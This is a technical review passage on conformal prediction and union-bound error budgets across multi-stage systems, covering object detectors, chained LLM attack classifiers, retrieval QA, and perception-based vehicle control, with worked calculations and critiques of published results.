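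Li, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking*, give missed detections their own share of the error budget. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and here means a calibration-conditional guarantee. They use Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object, then judges whether a given class is present in each region, and finally locates the object. The shares were 3% for proposals, 1% for presence and 6% for location. The proposal share can't be made arbitrarily small, because the detector produces a limited number of proposals and some objects have none even if the system keeps every proposal.

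The three shares add up to 10%. The theorems of Li and colleagues give 13% because the proposal error enters them twice, once with presence and once with location. The experiment's target was 20%, and the measured error for people and cars in COCO was 9.7%. Most of the gap between the target and the result therefore comes from leaving much of the budget unassigned, and very little from the union bound.

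The 9.7% is higher than expected. With about 6,000 calibration objects per stage and a very strict confidence level, the three thresholds should miss roughly 2.1%, 0.5% and 4.7% of objects, or 7.2% in total. A likely reason is that the last two stages were calibrated on the true boxes but in use receive the detector's less accurate proposals.

Their tracking results show this effect more clearly. The tracker links a detection in one video frame to a detection in the next if the two boxes overlap enough. The researchers again calibrated the overlap threshold on true boxes, then combined it with a detector that had a 20% share:

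| Share for links | Total budget | Measured share of links missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 13.6% |
| 0.5% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 2.3% |

Only the link threshold changed between the rows. In the last row, all errors together came to 2.3%, so the detector can't have caused more than that in any row. In the first row, the link threshold must therefore have missed at least 11.3% of links, although its share of the budget was 1%. The total stayed within the budget only because the detector used so little of its 20%. An engineer who checked only the total would not notice that the link error was at least 11 times its share.

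These budgets also cover only one link. Following a pedestrian through 30 frames takes 29 links, and at 0.5% per link their error budgets add up to 14.5%, not counting detection errors.

### One budget for the whole detector

Andéol and colleagues calibrate the confidence threshold, the box margins and the label sets on the same images. This is a problem because the confidence threshold, which determines which boxes reach the later steps, was itself chosen using those images. They therefore compute two confidence thresholds. The system in use has the more lenient one, which keeps more boxes. They calibrate the margins and label sets with the stricter one, which makes the errors look slightly worse because it keeps fewer boxes.

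The proof requires that keeping more boxes never increases the loss. But an additional box can increase the loss if it is matched to a true object and fits it less well than the previous match. The researchers therefore replace the loss with its smallest upper bound that never increases as more boxes are kept.

The method then adds the budgets for boxes and labels. Because losses can lie between 0 and 1, it uses a version of the union bound for losses, namely that the larger of two non-negative numbers is at most their sum. In a test on COCO with the detector DETR and 2,500 calibration images, boxes and labels each had a budget of 5%. The measured joint loss was between 8.3% and 10.0% in the best settings, against a total budget of 10%.

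The confidence step had a separate 2% share, so including it would raise the total to 12%. One version of this step checks only that there are at least as many boxes as true objects, not where the boxes are, so two boxes on one car could make up for a missing box on a pedestrian. The location step provides some protection because it pairs every true object with a reported box, even a distant one. An unreported pedestrian therefore usually counts as a location error unless the margin is very large.

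The pairing rule had a much larger effect on the results than the union bound. With the same 10% budget, the best settings for three rules gave:

| How the method pairs true objects with reported boxes | Increase in box size (side length) | Labels per object, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 6% | 44.3 |
| By predicted class | 1,424% | 1.04 |
| By a mixture of the two | 40% | 8.7 |

If the box closest to an object has the wrong class, the label set must be large enough to include the right one. If the box with the best class is on the other side of the image, the margin must reach across. Small boxes and small label sets are therefore not available together at this level. With a 20% budget, the mixed rule needed only 4% larger boxes and 0.9 labels per object. (The average can be below 1 because some label sets are empty.)

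Andéol and colleagues consider their joint guarantee too conservative and suggest looking for a tighter way to combine the budgets. But in their best settings, the sum of the budgets exceeded the measured loss by at most 1.7 percentage points, so better pairing would probably help more than a tighter combination. Conformal detection is also reaching standard engineering software. MathWorks' example *Quantify Uncertainty in Object Detection Using Split Conformal Prediction* covers labels and boxes and has been available since release R2026a.

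The guarantee still doesn't cover false alarms. In the COCO test, the strict count rule kept an average of 26 boxes per image. A planner that has to avoid every box and its margin may have no path left.

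## Two classifiers in a chain, calibrated separately

One team can calibrate all the parts of an object detector on the same images, but other systems combine models from different suppliers. These suppliers may disclose whether a prediction set contained the truth but not the scores behind it, so the buyer has to combine separate guarantees instead of setting one threshold for the whole chain. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Zhenpeng Li, August 2026) examines this situation with two classifiers that identify network attacks. With a 10% error budget, at least one classifier's prediction set missed the truth for an average of 7.3% of attacks. Cases where both missed on the same attack accounted for less than half of the gap between 7.3% and 10%, and proving such an overlap can take thousands of labelled examples.

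### How the chain works

The first stage classifies a record of network traffic as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. The second stage picks the attack's variant from four candidates in that category. For denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server so that nobody else can use it, the candidates are four known attack tools. At both stages, the nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. The error budget is 5% for each stage.

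The first stage passes on its whole label set, and the second stage runs once for each attack category in that set. If the set contains the true category, the second stage runs on that category, as it did during calibration. The chain fails only if the first set omits the true category or the second omits the true variant, so the union bound needs only two terms. The object detector of Li, Park and colleagues lacked this match between calibration and use.

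Zhenpeng Li tested six open language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on two collections of recorded traffic. The denial-of-service attacks came from CIC-IDS-2018 (500 for calibration and 3,500 for testing). The probes, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses, came from RT-IoT2022 (150 for calibration and 1,376 for testing). Each result is an average over five random splits of the data. Every test example was an attack, so the results do not show how often the chain raises a false alarm on normal traffic.

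The label sets almost never contained more than one label, and most misses were empty sets, which an operator can see and send to an analyst. The empty sets are partly a product of the method, because a threshold calibrated to a 5% error rate rejects about 5% of correct labels even if the model nearly always ranks the correct label first. When the first stage passed on its top choice instead, joint coverage rose from 92.7% to 94.3%, but that version has no coverage guarantee.

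### The exact formula for two stages

Let p1 and p2 be the chances that each stage misses, and let q12 be the chance that both miss the same input. Then

P(at least one miss) = p1 + p2 − q12.

Adding p1 and p2 counts twice every input that both stages miss, and subtracting q12 corrects this. The overlap q12 cannot exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, so if both stages miss 5% of inputs, the joint miscoverage is between 5% and 10%. For any two stages, the union bound is at most twice the true joint miscoverage.

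The overlap is related to the correlation ρ between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent:

q12 = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2)).

With 5% misses at each stage and ρ = 0.58, the overlap is 0.25% + 0.58 × 4.75%, or about 3%, and the joint miscoverage is 7%. With ρ = 0 it is 9.75%. The averages over the six models were:

| | CIC-IDS-2018 | RT-IoT2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between misses | 0.01 | 0.58 |
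| Range across models | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.78 |
| First-stage misses | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Second-stage misses | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Sum of the two | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| Attacks with at least one miss | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Attacks missed by both stages | 0.3% | 2.0% |

On CIC-IDS-2018, the union bound was almost exact. On RT-IoT2022, the actual miscoverage was 5.2 percentage points below the budget. Overlap accounted for only 2.0 of these points, and the other 3.2 arose because the two stages missed less often than their 5% shares allowed. Rounding the ranks with 150 calibration examples explains about 0.7 points. Chance may explain much of the rest, since the average of five calibration sets of this size has a standard error of about 0.8 points per stage.

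Tied scores are another possible cause. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, suspect them in a system that gives a reader two sets of passages, one supporting a claim and one contradicting it. They calibrated the sets separately with a 5% share each. On 1,196 claims with both kinds of evidence, each set included a valid passage for 96.0% of claims, and both did so for 92.1%, compared with the 92.2% expected if misses were independent. Almost all of the 2.1 points above the guaranteed 90% came from each set missing 4% of claims instead of the allowed 5%, and Jenkins and Cardei conclude that a tighter joint method would gain little. With 20% shares, the guarantee was 60% and the joint coverage was 69.4%, because even independent misses often coincide when they are this common.

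Zhenpeng Li also ran each first-stage classifier, with its threshold unchanged, on the other collection to see how a change in traffic affects the miss probabilities. In all 12 tests, none of the 2,000 label sets contained the true category. Two of the models still ranked the true category first for more than three quarters of the traffic, but with less confidence than their thresholds required. At least 96% of the sets were empty in every test, so an operator would notice the problem without knowing any true labels.

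### Three or more stages

Extending the two-stage formula to a longer chain by subtracting the overlap of every pair can give a number below the true probability. Suppose three stages always miss together, on 3% of inputs. The individual chances add up to 9%, as do the three pairwise overlaps, so the formula gives zero instead of 3%.

Subtracting all the overlaps from the sum of the individual chances gives a lower bound on the joint miscoverage, so an engineer who needs an upper bound can't use it. An input missed by N stages is counted N times in the sum of the individual chances and N(N−1)/2 times in the sum of the overlaps. The difference is 1 for one or two misses, 0 for three and −2 for four. Each missed input should be counted once, and the difference never exceeds 1.

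A valid upper bound subtracts only some of the overlaps. Draw the stages as points and connect them with lines so that every point can be reached from every other and no lines form a loop. This is a spanning tree, and it has one line fewer than there are stages. For any such tree,

P(at least one miss) ≤ (sum of the p_i) − (sum of the q_ij along the lines of the tree).

The proof uses the same count. Among N points, a drawing without loops has at most N−1 lines. An input missed by N stages therefore appears N times in the first sum and at most N−1 times in the second, so subtracting the second sum from the first counts it at least once. According to *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020), Hunter published the bound in 1976, and Kounias had found a special case in 1968.

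For example, suppose three stages miss 4%, 3% and 3% of inputs, respectively. Stages 1 and 2 miss the same 2% of inputs, stages 2 and 3 miss the same 1.5%, and stages 1 and 3 miss the same 1%.

| Overlaps subtracted | Result | Valid upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| None (union bound) | 10% | Yes |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | 7.5% | Yes |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 7% | Yes |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 6.5% | Yes |
| All three | 5.5% | No |

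The joint miscoverage is exactly 5.5% plus the chance that all three stages miss together. With these numbers, that chance is at least 0.5% and at most 1%, the smallest overlap. The joint miscoverage is therefore between 6% and 6.5%, and the best tree gives the upper end.

Pairwise overlaps alone can't narrow the range further, and the range is sometimes wide. Zhenpeng Li constructs two cases in which each of three stages misses half of all inputs and any two stages both miss 27% of inputs. At least one stage misses 73% of inputs in one case and 96% in the other.

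For longer chains, *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) describes how to choose a tree with Kruskal's algorithm, which repeatedly adds the largest remaining overlap that does not close a loop. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) applies the method to time steps, using both the best tree and a simpler one that links each step to the next and so needs only the overlaps between neighbouring steps. The simpler tree's bound counts a trajectory exactly once if all its misses come in one unbroken run, so it could remove much of the over-coverage in pedestrian forecasts.

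### When coinciding misses help and when they hurt

Overlap lowers the risk in a chain because a chain fails if any stage misses. A redundant system, such as a car with two brakes that can each stop it, fails only if both parts fail, so overlap raises the risk.

Zhenpeng Li illustrates this with two components that each fail 5% of the time and have a correlation of 0.3, the average over both collections:

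| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 9.75% | 8.3% |
| Both fail | 0.25% | 1.7% |

The correlation reduces the chain's risk by about 15% but makes the redundant pair's risk almost seven times as high. The average number of failures is the same in both columns.

With three or more stages, positive correlation between every pair does not guarantee a benefit. In the constructed case where 96% of inputs have a miss, each pair has a correlation of 0.08. If the stages were independent, only 87.5% of inputs would have a miss. The correlation comes from the 27% of inputs that all three stages miss, but most of the other misses fall on different inputs. A stronger condition called association, which limits how all the stages vary together, does guarantee a benefit but is harder to check.

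### What it costs to prove an overlap

To claim less than the union bound, an engineer has to show that the misses overlap or that the stages miss less often than their shares. This requires audit examples with known answers that played no part in calibration. Zhenpeng Li compares two ways to use them:

- A direct audit counts the examples with at least one miss and calculates an upper confidence limit for their true rate.
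- An audit in pieces calculates upper limits for p1 and p2 and a lower limit for q12, then combines them with the two-stage formula.

With 397 audit examples from CIC-IDS-2018 and 109 from RT-IoT2022, the direct audit gave an average limit of 12.4%, above the 10% budget. With 3,500 and 1,376 examples, it gave 8.6%, and the audit in pieces gave 9.9%. The small audit gave a higher limit because it had more statistical uncertainty. If 5 of 109 attacks have a miss, the observed rate is 4.6%, but the 99% upper confidence limit is nearly 12%. With 66 misses among 1,376 attacks, a similar rate, the limit is about 6.3%.

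The 8.6% is an average over two datasets with very different results. The limit was below 10% for all six models on RT-IoT2022 but for only one on CIC-IDS-2018. The direct audit's limit is also lower when stages miss less often than their shares, so the 8.6% doesn't measure overlap alone. The audit in pieces separates the two effects. Its limits for p1 and p2 added up to 10.6%, and the proven overlap reduced this by 0.7 points. The observed overlap averaged 1.1 points.

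Limiting the two miss rates and the double-miss rate separately gives a weaker result than limiting the rate of any miss directly, because each of the three limits needs its own allowance for chance. With two stages, the direct limit is the better choice, since anyone who can count the double misses can also count the examples with any miss. The separate limits are useful for longer chains when each audit covers only two stages at a time.

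How much data the engineer needs depends on what they want to show. Showing any overlap requires at least one double miss, and a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 3/q12 examples, or about 150 if the overlap q12 is 2% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Zhenpeng Li proves that no valid method can do much better. Proving that joint miscoverage is below the union bound can take far more data. If the true joint miscoverage is 9.75%, proving at 95% confidence that it is below 10% takes roughly 150,000 examples.

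Comparing these limits with the 10% budget undervalues the audit, however, because the 10% guarantee is marginal, while the audit limits apply to the calibrated chain that the operator will use. With 150 calibration examples and a 5% share, an engineer can be 97.5% confident only that a stage misses at most 8.5% of inputs. Calafiore's modular rule then gives a limit of 17% for two stages at 95% confidence, and even the small audit improves on that.

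### A correlation that came from the labels

In an earlier version of the experiment, the average correlation was much higher, at 0.78. The second stage in that version predicted an attack technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Zhenpeng Li later found that the category determined the technique in all 20,958 examples checked. The second stage was therefore repeating the first stage's task with different labels, so the two were almost bound to miss on the same examples.

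A less extreme version of this problem can arise whenever a detailed label determines a broader one, as "beagle" determines "dog". If the broad set always includes the category of every label in the detailed set, then whenever the broad set misses the true category, the detailed set also misses the true label. If the broad stage misses on 3% of inputs and the detailed stage on 5%, both miss on 3%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.77, whatever the models have learned.

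The joint miscoverage of such a chain is 5%, not 8%. But the broad stage adds no information, so the engineer could give the whole error budget to the detailed label and read the category from it. It would be a mistake to expect the same overlap in errors between stages that do different work.

In the corrected experiment, Zhenpeng Li also tested whether misses coincide because both stages use the same language model. On RT-IoT2022, the correlation between misses was 0.51 whether the stages used the same model or different ones. Randomly re-pairing the first-stage and second-stage results reduced it to about zero. Some attacks are hard for every model at both stages, so using models from different suppliers would have left the joint miscoverage about the same.

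### Calibrating the stages jointly

If the scores of all stages are available for the same calibration examples, joint calibration avoids the union bound, and Zhenpeng Li recommends it in that case. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, applies it to a chain of three stages that finds names in news text, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it one of 18 types. The score of an example is the largest of its three stage scores, without weights. With 1,000 calibration and 500 test examples, the joint coverage was:

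| Target | Each stage given the full budget | Bonferroni split | Joint calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

At the 90% target, the average set size was 1.083 labels for all three methods. Joint calibration reached 96.4% coverage and the Bonferroni split 93.4%, so joint calibration exceeded the target by more. Kotte treats this as an advantage because the sets were the same size, but higher coverage is not evidence that a method is less conservative. A less conservative method would come closer to 90% and produce smaller sets.

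The theorem in the paper also limits the coverage of joint calibration to 90.1% with 1,000 calibration examples and no ties. Ties are a likely reason for the excess, because coverage is the same at the 95% and 90% targets. If many examples share one score, the thresholds for both targets can equal that score.

Ties can't explain the 76.6% coverage at the 80% target, because they only raise coverage. Kotte suggests that a single threshold works less well when the error budget is large, but the guarantee should hold at every level. More likely, the calibration and test examples were not exchangeable. In a separate check of the first stage at a 95% target, test coverage was 90.6%. Pooling the two sets and randomly dividing them again raised coverage to an average of 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. An uneven Bonferroni split, with shares of 9%, 0.5% and 0.5%, also covered only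 83.4% of the test examples despite its 90% guarantee.

Another problem with these figures is that they count an example as covered if the chain is confident enough, even if it is wrong. The formulas for the first two stage scores use the model's confidence in its own top answer, the third uses the confidence in the best-fitting type, and none of them uses the correct answer.

The results with 200 calibration examples are closer to what the theory predicts. At the 90% target, joint calibration covered 93.4% of examples with 1.12 labels per set, while the Bonferroni split covered 96.4% with 1.27. If one stage were much harder than the others, the scores would need to be weighted or replaced by ranks, as they do for time steps.

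### Dividing the budget between modules

Zhenpeng Li also tried splitting the error budget unevenly, with 7% for one stage and 3% for the other. Joint coverage was 92.3% with equal shares, 92.3% when the first stage had the larger share and 91.8% when the second did. The two stages were about equally difficult, so there was little to gain from an uneven split. When modules differ more, the engineer should choose the split by its effect on the prediction sets.

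*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this for a system that answers questions in two steps. A retriever finds relevant passages in a text collection, and a language model answers the question from each passage. The retriever's share of the allowed error limits the probability that its set omits the most relevant passage, and the language model's share limits the probability that its answer set for that passage omits the correct answer. The final set combines the answers from all the retrieved passages, so by the union bound it omits the correct answer with probability at most the sum of the two shares.

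The division affects the size of the final set because a smaller share for the retriever means more passages, each of which can add wrong answers, and a smaller share for the language model means more answers per passage. To find a good balance, Li and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which tries a division, measures the average size of the final sets, updates a statistical model of how size depends on the division, and uses this model to choose the next division to try. They use 300 questions for the search, another 300 to set the final thresholds, and 400 for testing.

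With GPT-3.5 as the language model and a 90% target, the average number of different answers per set was:

| Questions | With the search | Without the search |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Natural Questions | 10.3 | 12.2 |
| TriviaQA | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| SQuAD | 12.6 | 14.1 |

Li and colleagues report an average reduction of 16.2% across two language models and the 80% and 90% targets. This average includes a calibration-conditional version, which had larger reductions than the marginal one. For GPT-3.5, the average reduction was about 10% with marginal guarantees and 17% with calibration-conditional ones. The size of the gain is uncertain because, at the 90% target, set sizes with the search varied by two or more answers between repetitions on three of the four collections. With only 300 questions, the search may have been fitting noise in the largest scores.

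Joint coverage was usually above the target because the language model sometimes gave the correct answer from a less relevant passage, or without any useful passage. In those cases a retriever miss did no harm, but the union bound still counted it as an error. This effect is separate from overlap between the two modules' errors. When Li and colleagues considered only the most relevant passage and multiplied the coverage rates of the two modules, the result was close to the target.

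The guarantee covers only the kind of question included in the experiments, where the relevant passage was among the retriever's first 20 results and the language model produced a correct answer within 30 attempts. If 5% of real questions failed this condition, a system with a 10% error budget could be wrong on up to 14.5% of all questions (5% plus 10% of the remaining 95%). Dividing the budget differently would not fix these failures, just as it would not recover objects that a detector never reports.

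Later work extends the search to systems that retrieve information several times before they answer. In *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use held-out questions to test many ways of dividing the error budget across these rounds, and choose one that balances correct answers against the number of rounds.

In some chains, the first model passes only one number to the second. For example, the first might predict demand for new cars from semiconductor prices, and the second might use that prediction to estimate used-car prices. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) splits the final error into the error the second model would make if it knew the true demand and the change in that error when it uses the predicted demand. The sum of these two parts is at least as large as the final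 error. If the thresholds for the two parts have error shares c and d, the final error is at most the sum of the thresholds with probability at least 1 − c − d.

This requires calibration data that include the true intermediate values. An engineer with such data could also calibrate the final error directly, which needs no split and would usually give a narrower interval. Separating the errors lets the engineer see which model has become less accurate and retrain only that one.

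## A vehicle steered by learned perception: error over a whole run

A vehicle that steers by learned perception works in a loop, unlike a chain of classifiers, which processes each input once. A neural network estimates the vehicle's state, such as its position on a track, from a camera image. The controller steers according to this estimate, and the vehicle's movement determines the next image. One bad estimate can therefore send the vehicle towards a wall. Safety proofs usually assume that every estimate in the run is within its error bound.

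*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a proof in two steps. It first bounds the perception error with conformal prediction, because no reliable mathematical model describes how images lead to errors. It then uses these bounds in a reachability analysis. This analysis starts from all possible initial states and uses the known equations of motion and controller to find every state the vehicle could reach at each step if the errors stay within their bounds. If none of these reachable sets touches a wall, the vehicle can hit one only if at least one estimate is outside its bound.

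### Bounds by region

Perception errors often depend more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been driving. For example, a racing car may misjudge its position near a corner, which it reaches at different times in different runs. A bound for each time step then has to be wide at every step when some run might be near the corner. Geng and colleagues instead divide the possible states into M regions and give each region its own bound.

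For each region, a recorded run's score is the largest perception error at any step the vehicle spent there. Ordinary conformal prediction with a share α_i then gives a bound η_i such that, with probability at least 1−α_i, a new run has no error above η_i while the vehicle is in region i, however many steps it spends there. The vehicle is always in one of the M regions, so if all M bounds hold, they cover every perception error in the run. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most α_1 + … + α_M.

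The sum has one term per region, however long the run. Splitting a 5% budget equally over 90 time steps gives each step 1/1800, which requires at least 1,799 calibration runs. Splitting it over seven regions gives each region 1/140, which requires at least 139 calibration runs that enter that region.

A run that never enters a region can't have a miss there. If 40% of runs enter a region and the engineer calibrates on those runs alone, the region uses at most 40% of its share of the error budget. Including the other runs with a score of zero would let the engineer use the rest and get a smaller bound.

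Geng and colleagues cut the state space into box-shaped regions and use a genetic algorithm to search for good cuts and shares. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random candidates. In each round, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest with mixtures and random variations of the survivors. The best candidate after 100 rounds is used. The search favours small bounds in regions that vehicles often visit and at early steps, because an early error has more time to enlarge the later reachable sets. The search uses separate runs from those that set the bounds, so the regions and shares are fixed before calibration.

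### Two case studies

The first case study was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. Of the 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, the experiment used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. It compared a union bound over regions with joint calibration over time, which used Cleaveland and colleagues' weighted maximum and needed no union bound.

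The target was 95% coverage. With equal shares for the regions, the results were:

| Method | Total width of the reachable sets | Test runs within all bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Four regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Joint calibration over time (smallest sets of four versions) | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

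With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller than with the best time-based bounds, but with two regions they were larger than with any of the four time-based versions. The size of the sets therefore depended more here on how well the groups matched the pattern of errors than on whether the method used a union bound.

The union bound also had almost no slack. With seven equal shares and 1,500 calibration runs, the regional miss probabilities add up to about 4.7% if every run enters every region, and 4.8% of test runs had a miss. Letting the search choose unequal shares reduced the total width by at most 3.5%. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which used fixed shares.

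The second case study was a simulated racing car, a tenth of normal size, taking a corner. The car used LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, to estimate its position relative to a reference path. Each run had 50 steps and lasted five seconds. The best regional bounds gave reachable sets with a total area of 2.456 square metres, only 0.5% less than the 2.469 for the best time-based bounds. The guaranteed distance from the walls was slightly larger with the regional bounds, at 20.95 centimetres compared with 19.82.

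The regional bounds covered 97.5% of the racing car's test runs, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the union bound. Coverage would also be higher if only some runs entered certain regions, so this figure alone does not show how often misses coincided. Geng and colleagues suggest weighting the regions and calibrating them jointly. On Mountain Car, this could not free much of the error budget, because the regions already used nearly all of it.

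The limit on the number of branches in the analysis affected the racing results far more than the choice of bounds. The car always steered fully left or fully right. When some states in the reachable set led to left steering and others to right, the analysis split into branches, then merged similar ones to save time. Raising the limit from 25 to 300 branches per step reduced the total area from 3.885 to 2.456 square metres and increased the guaranteed distance from the walls from 9 to 21 centimetres, but it also increased the computing time from 49 to 213 hours.

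Regional bounds can also help a controller while it is running. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes robots that use a camera to follow a leader. The controller keeps a small margin when the leader is clearly in view and a larger one near the edge of the camera's range. But a running controller has only the estimated state, so near a boundary it could use the bound for the wrong region. It could avoid this by using the largest bound among all regions the true state could be in.

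### One threshold per run or a share per sample

A Kalman filter estimates its own uncertainty at every step. Weisman and colleagues use this estimate to set how the region's size varies during a run, and use conformal prediction to correct the overall scale. To cover a run of T samples, they calibrate either each sample at α/T or the largest score in the run at α.

The choice between the two methods changed the width by no more than about 10%, as the comparison with joint calibration showed. Covering the whole run had a larger effect. The table gives the widths for runs of 100 samples with a 5% budget, as multiples of the filter's own 95% interval for a single sample. (Weisman and colleagues report whole-run widths relative to the filter's interval at level α/T, which is 1.78 times as wide.)

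| System | Each sample covered 95% of the time | Whole run, one threshold | Whole run, share α/T per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Linear, heavier-tailed noise | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Nonlinear | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Nonlinear, with a wrong model in the filter | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Covering every sample in the run made the intervals 1.3 to 2.3 times as wide as covering each sample separately. Both whole-run methods missed about 5% of runs or fewer. For comparison, Weisman and colleagues used the filter's own intervals at level α/T without calibrating them. These missed 3.4% of runs in the first system, 13.8% in the second, 67.5% in the third and all of them in the fourth. The union bound limits missed runs to 5% for these intervals only if the filter's model of the errors is correct.

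The shape of the regions also affected their size. In the two nonlinear systems, Weisman and colleagues trained a neural network to set the upper and lower ends of the interval separately. This made the intervals about a quarter narrower when they used a single threshold for the whole run.

A share of α/T requires at least 1,999 calibration runs in these tests, compared with 19 for a single threshold. In other tests, with two or three state variables and 50 samples per run, Weisman and colleagues calibrated their learned methods on 800 runs. That is too few for a share of 0.1%, which requires 999, but enough for joint calibration. The hardest of these systems was the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which small errors grow quickly. The method with the smallest single-sample regions needed 3.4 times the volume to cover a whole run, and it missed 3.5% of runs.

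*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) rejects the union bound over time steps as too conservative and uses weighted maximum scores instead. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the equal split for robots that plan from camera images, and sets the threshold to infinity when there is too little data for each share of the allowed error. Its calibration examples are single transitions from one time step to the next, so each recorded run can supply many. But transitions in one run share the same conditions, as objects in one image do, so thousands of transitions from a few runs can provide much less information than thousands of runs.

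### A bound for the run inside a controller

In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) use a run-level bound to steer a simulated vehicle between round obstacles. The vehicle measures its position with some noise and estimates its velocity. In each of 500 calibration runs, the score is the largest distance between the true and estimated state at any sampling time. With a 5% error budget, the threshold is 0.0742. Each run lasts five seconds and has 251 sampling times, so splitting the budget equally across them would have needed at least 5,019 calibration runs.

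The controller uses this threshold as an extra margin around each obstacle. Before the run, Jahanshahi and Chen compute the set of estimated states from which the vehicle can still avoid the enlarged obstacles for the rest of the five seconds. During the run, an ordinary controller outputs a command. If the command would take the estimated state out of this safe set, a filter changes the command as little as necessary. As long as the estimation error is within the margin, the true position stays outside the real obstacles.

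The calibrated threshold covers only the sampling times, which are 0.02 seconds apart. To cover the moments between them, Jahanshahi and Chen assume that the error changes at a rate of at most L_ε times its current size, plus a constant w. If the error is at most r at one sampling time, then τ seconds later it is at most

r e^(L_ε τ) + (w/L_ε)(e^(L_ε τ) − 1).

For L_ε = 0, the bound is r + wτ. The calibrated threshold applies again at the next sampling time, so this growth does not accumulate over the run.

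In the experiment, L_ε = 0 and w = 0.0146, so the margin grows by only 0.0003 between samples. These values look too small for a worst-case guarantee, because the allowed disturbance alone can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second in each direction. Taking the worst case for both the disturbance and the measurement noise gives L_ε ≈ 2.24 and w ≈ 0.32. The margin then grows from 0.0742 to about 0.084 before the next sample, a modest increase of 13% because the samples are close together.

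### Probability adds up and errors grow

Errors can build up much faster when a model predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions, with no new measurement to correct them. Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, bound the error after k such steps. Their bound combines two separate kinds of accumulation:

- Each step adds a new error, which exceeds the conformal threshold q with probability at most α. By the union bound, the chance that any of the k new errors exceeds q is at most kα.
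- The model also carries the old error forward. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the new errors are all at most q, the total error is at most q after one step, Lq + q after two, and q(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) after k.

For α = 1% and k = 50, the two bounds are:

| Lipschitz constant L | Chance that any new error exceeds q | Bound on the total error |
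|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | at most 50% | 9.9q |
| 1 | at most 50% | 50q |
| 1.1 | at most 50% | about 1,164q |

With L = 1.1 and a one-step threshold of one centimetre, the bound on the total error is 11.6 metres, and it holds with a probability of only 50%. An engineer could calibrate the largest of the 50 one-step errors in each run at 5%, which would reduce the bound on the failure probability from 50% to 5%. The factor of 1,164 would stay the same, and the threshold q would usually be larger.

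The engineer could also calibrate the total error directly, as in the pedestrian forecasts. This replaces the worst-case growth with the growth in the recorded runs, which may be much smaller. But if the model does amplify its errors, the regions will still be large.

Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues compared their bound with joint calibration on a simulated rotating system over five steps. Their bound had an average radius of 0.386, compared with 3.014 for joint calibration, but its guarantee was weaker. It allowed a 2.5% chance of error at each step, so it guaranteed only 87.5% coverage over all five steps, compared with 97.5% for joint calibration. The measured coverage was 89.1% for their bound and 97.5% for joint calibration.

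The difference in size comes from the shocks in the simulated system. Large shocks occur on 2.2% of steps, just under the 2.5% level, so the one-step threshold does not have to cover them. Two shocks never occur within five steps of each other, so 5 × 2.2% = 11% of test paths contain one, almost exactly the 10.9% that the bound missed. The union bound is therefore nearly exact here. To guarantee 97.5% over five steps, the one-step level would have to be 0.5%, and q would have to cover the shocks, whose size is about 3. The model's Lipschitz constant is about 1, so the average radius would be about 9, three times that of joint calibration.

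Feedback can limit the growth of errors. In *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, Hirano and Tsukamoto (2026) design a controller that steers a vehicle back towards its planned path, multiplying the remaining error by a factor γ < 1 at each step. With γ in place of L in the sum, the error stays below about q/(1−γ) however long the run is, apart from a constant that depends on how the controller measures errors. With γ = 0.9, the limit is about ten times the one-step threshold. They tested the controller on a simulated car and a real flapping-wing drone.

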